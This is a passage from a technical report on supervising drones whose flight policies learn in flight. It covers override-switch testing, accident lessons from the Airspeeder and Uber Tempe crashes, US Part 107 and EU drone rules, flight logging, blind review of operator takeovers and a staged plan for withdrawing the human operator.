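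With this module, humans controlled the arm 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% when a person made all the corrections. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. But the human intervention rate leaves out the time when the module was helping, so a policy could need constant help and still have a rate near zero. A log for such a system has to record whether the policy, the module or the human was in control at each step, and the normal test has to remove help from both the module and the human.

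The two papers also show the risk of comparing intervention rates across papers. Both use the same type of arm, include a whiteboard-wiping task, and test the same earlier method, in which a human makes the corrections. The human intervention rate for that method on that task is 30.5% in one paper and 63.11% in the other. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but comparing a new method from one paper with the old method from the other could make the new method look much better or worse than it is.

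Both modules keep a human as a backup. A module reacts within a fraction of a second and applies the same threshold on every flight, but people can recognise hazards nobody planned for, such as smoke from a battery or a child climbing over the net. The Tempe software had no category for a person crossing in the wrong place, whereas any driver watching the road would have understood that the woman was crossing.

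Using both is sensible, but it makes the human's job harder. At an intervention rate of 0.77%, the operator is in control for less than half a minute per hour. The module handles the ordinary mistakes, so the operator gets little practice and has to deal with only the strangest situations. These come after long quiet periods, in which people miss things. A team could keep the operator in practice by scheduling some takeovers or having the operator fly part of each session by hand.

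For a drone flying among trees or pillars, it is probably best for an automatic monitor to handle the obstacles its sensors detect reliably and for the operator to handle everything else. A learned module could help with unproductive flying, such as circling in a dead end, where a wrong decision wastes only time. It is too early to trust one to prevent crashes, because both of these modules were tested on robot arms that can stop safely.

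### What a check before the flight can catch

The Airspeeder's crew tested the kill switch before take-off and it worked, but this only showed that it worked at close range at that moment. The crew had tested the radio range the day before, but only for the pilot's controls. They took the control box out of the aircraft and walked it to the edge of the flying area, so the test couldn't show whether the aluminium frame would block the signal.

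| Fault or possible fault | Could a check beforehand have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Airspeeder: transmitter in the wrong mode | Yes, by reading its settings |
| Airspeeder: only one kill switch, and no battery or altitude telemetry | Yes, by comparing the equipment with the safety documents |
| Airspeeder: kill signal too weak in part of the flying area | Yes, by testing it from the boundary with the box installed |
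| Airspeeder: throttle held after a lost link | Yes, by switching off the transmitter with the propellers removed |
| Airspeeder: circuits weakened by the hard landing | Perhaps, by inspecting them and testing them under vibration |
| Airspeeder: kill switch failing after take-off | No, this needs a two-way link |
| Uber car: no hard braking for a person crossing the road | Yes, by driving at a dummy on a closed track |
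| Uber car: safety driver watching a phone | No, this needs supervision during the drive |

The crew also skipped a required check in a low hover just after take-off. The AAIB says the check might have revealed a problem, but the aircraft flew normally for about a minute afterwards, so it would probably have passed. Uber could have carried out the track test with the motorised dummies it already used to train its safety drivers to watch for pedestrians. These could have shown what the car did if the driver failed to react.

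A drone team can test most of its override in a few minutes. With the propellers off and the policy's computer running, one person carries the drone to the far edge of the flying area while the operator moves the switch, and the autopilot's log should show each change. They then freeze the policy's program, switch off the transmitter and press the motor kill, checking the drone's response each time. Before training begins, the operator takes over from the policy in a low hover and hands control back. The team should mark that takeover as a test and leave it out of the training data, or the policy will be penalized for a flight in which it did nothing wrong.

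## Rules and audits: showing that the oversight works

A team can check the override switch in a few minutes, but showing that the operator uses it well takes much longer. US and EU rules require somebody who can take control of the drone, but they set no standard for how quickly that person must react or how good their judgement must be. The rules also affect where a team can run a normal test, because a flight that nobody can interrupt has a different legal status from one that somebody can interrupt.

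### What the pilot must be able to do

*Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR, 2016) sets the US federal rules for most non-recreational drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Every flight needs a "remote pilot in command", who is directly responsible for it. Under section 107.19, this pilot must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to keep it within the rules. The pilot must also make sure that a loss of control "for any reason" would pose no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property. Those reasons presumably include a policy flying the drone badly.

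A person without a certificate may fly a drone under a certified pilot's direct supervision if that pilot can "immediately take direct control". This rule is about human trainees, but a learning policy under an operator's override is in much the same position.

Someone on the team must also watch the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight, so a pilot who flies by the drone's camera needs an observer. One pilot can't speed up training by supervising several drones at once without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

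*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) governs drone flights in the EU. In EU law, the "UAS operator" is the person or organisation running the flights, and the "remote pilot" is the person holding the remote controller. A team needs no advance permission for the "open" category, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in the pilot's sight and fly no higher than 120 metres. In the "specific" category, the national authority normally must approve a risk assessment first. The "certified" category is for the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers.

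A home-built research drone of 1.6 kg would normally fly in subcategory A3 of the open category. It must then stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas, and away from uninvolved people. The pilot must be able to keep control except when the radio link fails, and must not fly when too tired to do the job.

A pilot can meet all these requirements without ever rescuing a drone. The exam for A3 has 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 75%. The US certificate requires a test of aeronautical knowledge, or a course for people who already fly aircraft. It does not require a flying test.

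Official accident records don't measure the operator's performance either. Under Part 107, pilots must report serious injuries, any loss of consciousness, and damage of more than $500 to property other than the drone. They don't have to report a crash into a tree that destroys only the drone, or a takeover just before the drone would have hit somebody.

The FAA has proposed further rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, lists flight testing among the intended uses. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, the proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 but did not make its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108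 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the new rules take effect, a US team has to plan around Part 107.

### Flying without an override

The European Commission defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The legal test is therefore whether the operator can take over, whether the drone is following a simple programmed route or a policy that began learning this morning. A drone that learns in flight is not flying autonomously in this sense if its operator can override it.

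The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2020), does not allow autonomous drones in the open category, because they need more verification than that category provides. A team that wants to disconnect the override outdoors would therefore have to apply in the specific category.

EASA's page explaining this, *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, describes the two kinds of drone slightly differently from the regulation. It describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to fly safely without a pilot's intervention, and an automatic drone as one that follows a route set before take-off. A half-trained policy fits neither description. The regulation is the binding text, but a team would be wise to ask its national authority to confirm the category in writing.

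A broken radio link doesn't make a flight autonomous. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which uses the same definition, says this about automatic return after a lost link in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*. A draft of the EU guidance, EASA's *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, likewise doesn't count the parts of a flight in which the pilot loses the ability to intervene as autonomous. The draft also puts indoor flights outside the regulation.

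| Flight | EU drone regulation | US Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, operator overrides freely | Open category possible | Allowed if the flight meets the other rules |
| Outdoors, working switch kept for listed emergencies | Open category possible | Probably allowed on the same terms |
| Outdoors, override disconnected | Autonomous operation, so not in the open category | Conflicts with section 107.19 |
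| Indoors, override disconnected | Does not apply, according to EASA's draft | Does not normally apply |

In the US, the FAA can waive some Part 107 rules, including those on keeping the drone in sight and flying several at once, but it can't waive section 107.19. The team would need another legal route, such as an individual exemption.

But the switch can stay connected during a normal test. As in the netted flights described earlier, the operator can reserve it for dangers listed beforehand. The pilot can still intervene, as the law requires, and if the team reports every use of the switch, the results still describe how the policy flies alone.

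The rules are less clear on whether the pilot may let the drone hit something. The US rules on hazards and recklessness concern other people and their property, so they seem to allow a team to fly into its own foam pillars. In the EU's open category, the pilot must end a flight that poses a risk to "property", with no exception for the team's own. Taken literally, that would require the pilot to end the flight before the drone hit a pillar, which would spoil the test. Probably no authority would insist on this for foam, but if the drone might hit a farmer's fruit tree, the team should get the farmer's consent. The drone regulation doesn't apply indoors, though workplace safety law still does.

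In the specific category, an organisation with permission to fly autonomously must still assign the pilot's duties for every phase of the flight, including the duty to stop when continuing might endanger somebody. If no person can stop the drone, a system on board must do it. The organisation must also use a drone designed so that a failure won't make it leave its permitted space or kill anyone. These are reasonable requirements for any team to meet before it flies a drone without a human operator.

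### Policies that keep changing

Aviation authorities find a policy much easier to assess if it stops learning before anyone relies on it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which change during use. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published the same year, is about models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. Neither document prevents a research team from training a drone in flight, but a company seeking approval for a drone that keeps learning in service has little established guidance to follow.

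Test results apply only to the version of a policy that was tested, so it helps to freeze the policy during each flight. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach with a pair of robot arms that learned tasks such as folding a towel while a person stood by to take over. The software trained continuously in the background but changed the policy controlling the arms only between attempts.

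A team can't repeat a full normal test after every update, so it needs a way to decide which updates are small. It could run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and compare their commands. This would catch a large change, but a small one can still matter if it persists. On the 2018 drone, a difference of 0.02 radians in tilt is a fifth of the policy's limit and changes the acceleration by about 0.2 metres per second squared. If it lasts two seconds, the drone ends up 0.4 metres from where the old version would have put it, which could be the whole gap between the drone and a pillar. The team can therefore use the comparison to decide that a policy needs retesting, but not to rule retesting out.

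In the EU's specific category, an organisation has to apply for an updated authorisation after any "significant changes" to the operation or its safety measures. The rules leave open whether retraining the policy counts as a significant change. The sensible course is to agree in the original application how much the policy may change, and to rely on the net and the boundary, which stay the same, to keep people nearby safe.

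The EU's AI Act probably adds few requirements for research flights. As adopted in 2024, it excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, and this exclusion has applied since February 2025. It also excludes testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university team flying only for a study can therefore be more confident that it is exempt than a company testing an orchard drone it plans to sell.

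Even for that company, the Act's human-oversight article probably wouldn't apply directly. The article requires, among other things, that a person can stop a high-risk system. For unmanned aircraft, lawmakers left most such requirements to future aviation rules, so the article has no fixed start date for a drone of this kind. The Act's separate procedure for real-world testing covers a list of other high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control.

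### Choosing and supervising the operator

Companies that test automated cars have had to think harder about the person at the controls. SAE J3018, a guidance document for road tests of prototype automated vehicles, treats the fallback test driver as part of the safety case. A companion guide by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium divides the problem into selecting, training and overseeing the driver. That division works well for drones, though the details below are suggestions, not requirements from either document.

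Operator selection should start with the flying that a rescue requires. An operator needs to be able to turn the drone away from a tree, even when the drone is flying towards them, and whether it starts tilted or in a hover. Good racing pilots may do this easily but still be too quick to take over. A team should therefore include flights in which nothing goes wrong and count how often the candidate takes over anyway.

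Operators can begin training in a simulator, then practise handling deliberate faults during slow flights behind a net. Each operator should also practise giving control back, since ending a takeover at the wrong moment can cause another emergency.

Rest is easier to arrange for drone operators than for drivers, because a drone has to land when its battery runs low. Two operators could swap at every battery change. The European Commission already requires organisations in the specific category to use controls that don't cause unreasonable fatigue. It also lists workload management and handover among the skills their pilots need.

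Somebody should also watch the operator. The observer defined in law doesn't do this, because their task is to watch the drone and the sky. Uber introduced live monitoring of its operators after the Tempe crash. A small team without such monitoring can ask a colleague to stand where they can see the operator's eyes and hands, and give that colleague authority to end the session.

### Before the flight

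An audit begins by measuring the whole override, including the operator. The deliberate steering faults suggested earlier can provide these measurements, and the limit for a run of flights without a crash also applies to response times. If the operator responds within some time T in all of 20 tests, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of responses are slower than T. Getting below 5% takes 59 tests, all with responses within T. These limits hold only for conditions like those of the tests, so most tests should happen unannounced during ordinary sessions.

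The slowest time then sets the speed limit. If the drone has d metres of clear air ahead, brakes at a and starts to respond after t seconds, the fastest speed from which it can stop is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With 2 metres of clear air and braking at 5 metres per second squared, an operator who always responds within 1 second can stop a drone flying at up to 1.7 metres per second in time. If the slowest response takes 2.6 seconds, the limit drops to 0.75 metres per second. If 1 second is only the average response time, a team that based its speed limit on it would let the drone fly more than twice as fast as the slowest response allows.

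Link-loss trials need the same care. Under Part 107, the pilot must check before each flight that the control links are working. This check doesn't show what the drone does when the links stop working, so whenever the team changes the aircraft, the settings or the flying area, it should repeat the earlier transmitter-off check and then switch the transmitter off in a low hover.

The team should also write down its stop criteria before anyone is tempted to carry on. Some of them end a flight:

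- a person enters the area
- the drone leaves its permitted space
- the camera images reach the policy too late

Some events should end the whole session because they cast doubt on the override itself. These include a switch movement that the autopilot didn't receive, a response slower than any in the tests, and a crash that nobody can explain.

To define the permitted space, a team can borrow the layout of the EU's standard scenario for flights over controlled ground. It surrounds the planned flying area with a contingency area at least 10 metres wide, and adds a buffer outside that to protect people on the ground. A learning drone could fly under its learned policy within the planned flying area. If it crossed into the contingency area, the operator would take over, regardless of what the policy seemed to be doing.

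### What to record in flight

The robot-arm study by Gu and colleagues is a good model for the log. At every step, their system stored the action the robot carried out and whether the policy or the human had produced it. They treated this as a record of who acted, not of who was right. They also tested each finished policy in 20 attempts per task with no takeovers, and used the intervention rate only to measure how much work the human had to do.

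The drone log needs more than theirs, because more systems can take control and delays matter more in the air.

| Entry at each step | What it is for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Command carried out | Reconstructing the flight | Gu and colleagues |
| Who was in control | Finding every takeover and handback | Gu and colleagues for human and policy; adding the monitor and the failsafes is a suggestion |
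| Policy version | Linking each result to one policy | Gu and colleagues, who changed versions only between attempts |
| Command the policy proposed | Checking whether it had begun to correct itself | Conrad and colleagues distinguish it from the executed command; logging it throughout is a suggestion |
| Times of the image, the command and the motor response | Separating a slow policy from a slow link or operator | Suggestion |
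| Switch position sent and received | Detecting a failed override | Suggestion, prompted by the Airspeeder accident |
| Reason for the takeover, added after landing | Separating danger from routine | Suggestion |

The policy's proposed command is most useful to a reviewer at the moment of the takeover. If the drone was heading for a branch and the policy had already ordered a hard turn, the takeover may have been unnecessary. Proposals from a second later are much less useful, because by then the policy is responding to a position that the operator chose.

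Gu and colleagues also discarded failed and aborted attempts so that the policy learned only from successes. This is a reasonable way to choose training data, but an audit needs those attempts too. The drone team should keep two sets of files, one for training and a complete one that nobody can edit. EU law already requires organisations in the specific category to keep records of their operations, including unusual occurrences, for at least three years.

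### Reviewing takeovers blind

The log records when the operator took over but not whether that was a good decision. A second operator should review a sample of takeovers without knowing how they ended. The reviewer watches a recording that stops just before the takeover and decides whether to take over, wait or leave the policy alone. The sample also includes clips without takeovers, because a reviewer who knew that somebody had seen a danger in every clip would probably see one too. Wei and colleagues took a similar precaution by not telling their pilot which controller was flying.

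The recording should include a view from the ground with sound, so that the reviewer sees and hears roughly what the operator did. Conrad and colleagues note that a remote pilot may have information that the policy lacks, such as other aircraft's flight plans. On a test field, the operator may hear a colleague shout or a motor failing. A reviewer with only the drone's camera picture might call a takeover needless when the operator had a good reason for it.

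Missed takeovers are harder to count than needless ones, because they could be anywhere in the hours when the operator did nothing. The team can look first where the drone came closest to an obstacle. Suppose a session yields 1,000 clips without a takeover, and in 40 of them the drone passed within half a metre of something. The reviewer watches all 40 and finds six in which the operator should have stepped in. Of the other 960, the reviewer watches a random 60 and finds one. The estimate for the session is

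6 + 960 × (1/60) = 22 missed takeovers.

Sixteen of the 22 come from a single clip, so the true number could easily be several times higher or much lower. The close passes still deserve priority, but a team that reviewed only those would have reported six.

Two reviewers can agree on most clips by chance. If each picks 10% of clips at random as needing a takeover, they will agree on about 82% of all clips (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agree on 90% of clips, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate. With a kappa that low, the team should work out why its reviewers disagree before it blames the operator.

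Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because two people can both overlook the same thin wire and neither can know what the policy would have done next. Their verdicts are best used to check the operator's consistency, alongside the measured distances to obstacles. The team should also review each handback separately to see whether the drone approaches danger again in the seconds that follow.

Ideally, the person who runs the review has no stake in the result. The EU requires organisations certified to approve their own drone flights to have an independent function that monitors whether they follow the rules. Its findings go to a named manager, who has to act on them. A research group of four can't set up a separate department, but it can ask a neighbouring laboratory to choose the clips.

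### Withdrawing the operator in stages

A team that wants its drone to fly alone has to reduce the operator's role at some point. The stages below are a suggestion, and their numbers are not legal requirements. The stages use the earlier limits on the crash rate after a run of crash-free flights, and require a frozen policy from the second stage onwards.

| Stage | Operator's role | Condition for moving on |
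|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Takes over whenever a crash looks likely | The override has passed its tests, and the team can afford the crashes it might see next |
| Normal test in an enclosure | Uses the switch only for listed dangers | 59 flights in different layouts without a collision (crash rate below 5%) |
| Normal test in the field, at low speed and away from bystanders | The same | 299 flights without a collision (below 1%), and legal permission for the next stage |
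| Flight without an operator | None | Not applicable; flies only in the conditions already tested |

The drone should go back at least one stage after a collision, a new policy version or a move to a different kind of place. Using the switch counts as a collision only if the policy caused the danger. If something else caused it, such as a dog running onto the field, the team should repeat that flight.

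At 0.6 metres per second, the orchard drone takes a little over four minutes to fly a 150-metre row, so the 299 rows in the third stage would need about 21 hours of flying and 100 batteries. Many teams will settle for fewer flights. They should then state the weaker limit those flights support, and keep the operator.

The intervention rate doesn't appear among the conditions, because using it would give the operator a reason to delay each rescue.

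The first decision to remove protection still depends on supervised data, which can't show how the policy flies alone, whatever threshold the team chooses. The team can run the enclosed test without knowing that the policy is safe, as long as it knows it can accept the consequences if the policy turns out to be unsafe.

The earlier record of 100 flights had 21 crashes or takeovers, so the policy's own crash rate is no more than about 29% in the same conditions. If a crash behind the net costs $300 to repair, 59 flights at that rate would cost about $5,000 on average. The team could also stop after the third crash, when it would have spent about $900 and learned that the policy isn't ready. Either way, it can make the decision without knowing how many takeovers were necessary.

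This answer gets weaker when the drone leaves the enclosure. A clean record among foam pillars doesn't show how often the drone could crash among branches, so the first field flights again depend partly on judgement. Flying slowly in an empty orchard, with the farmer's consent, limits the damage from a mistake, as the net did before. Once people may be underneath the drone, a crash could mean more than a repair bill, and the case for flying without an operator has to rest on flights that the policy has already completed on its own.
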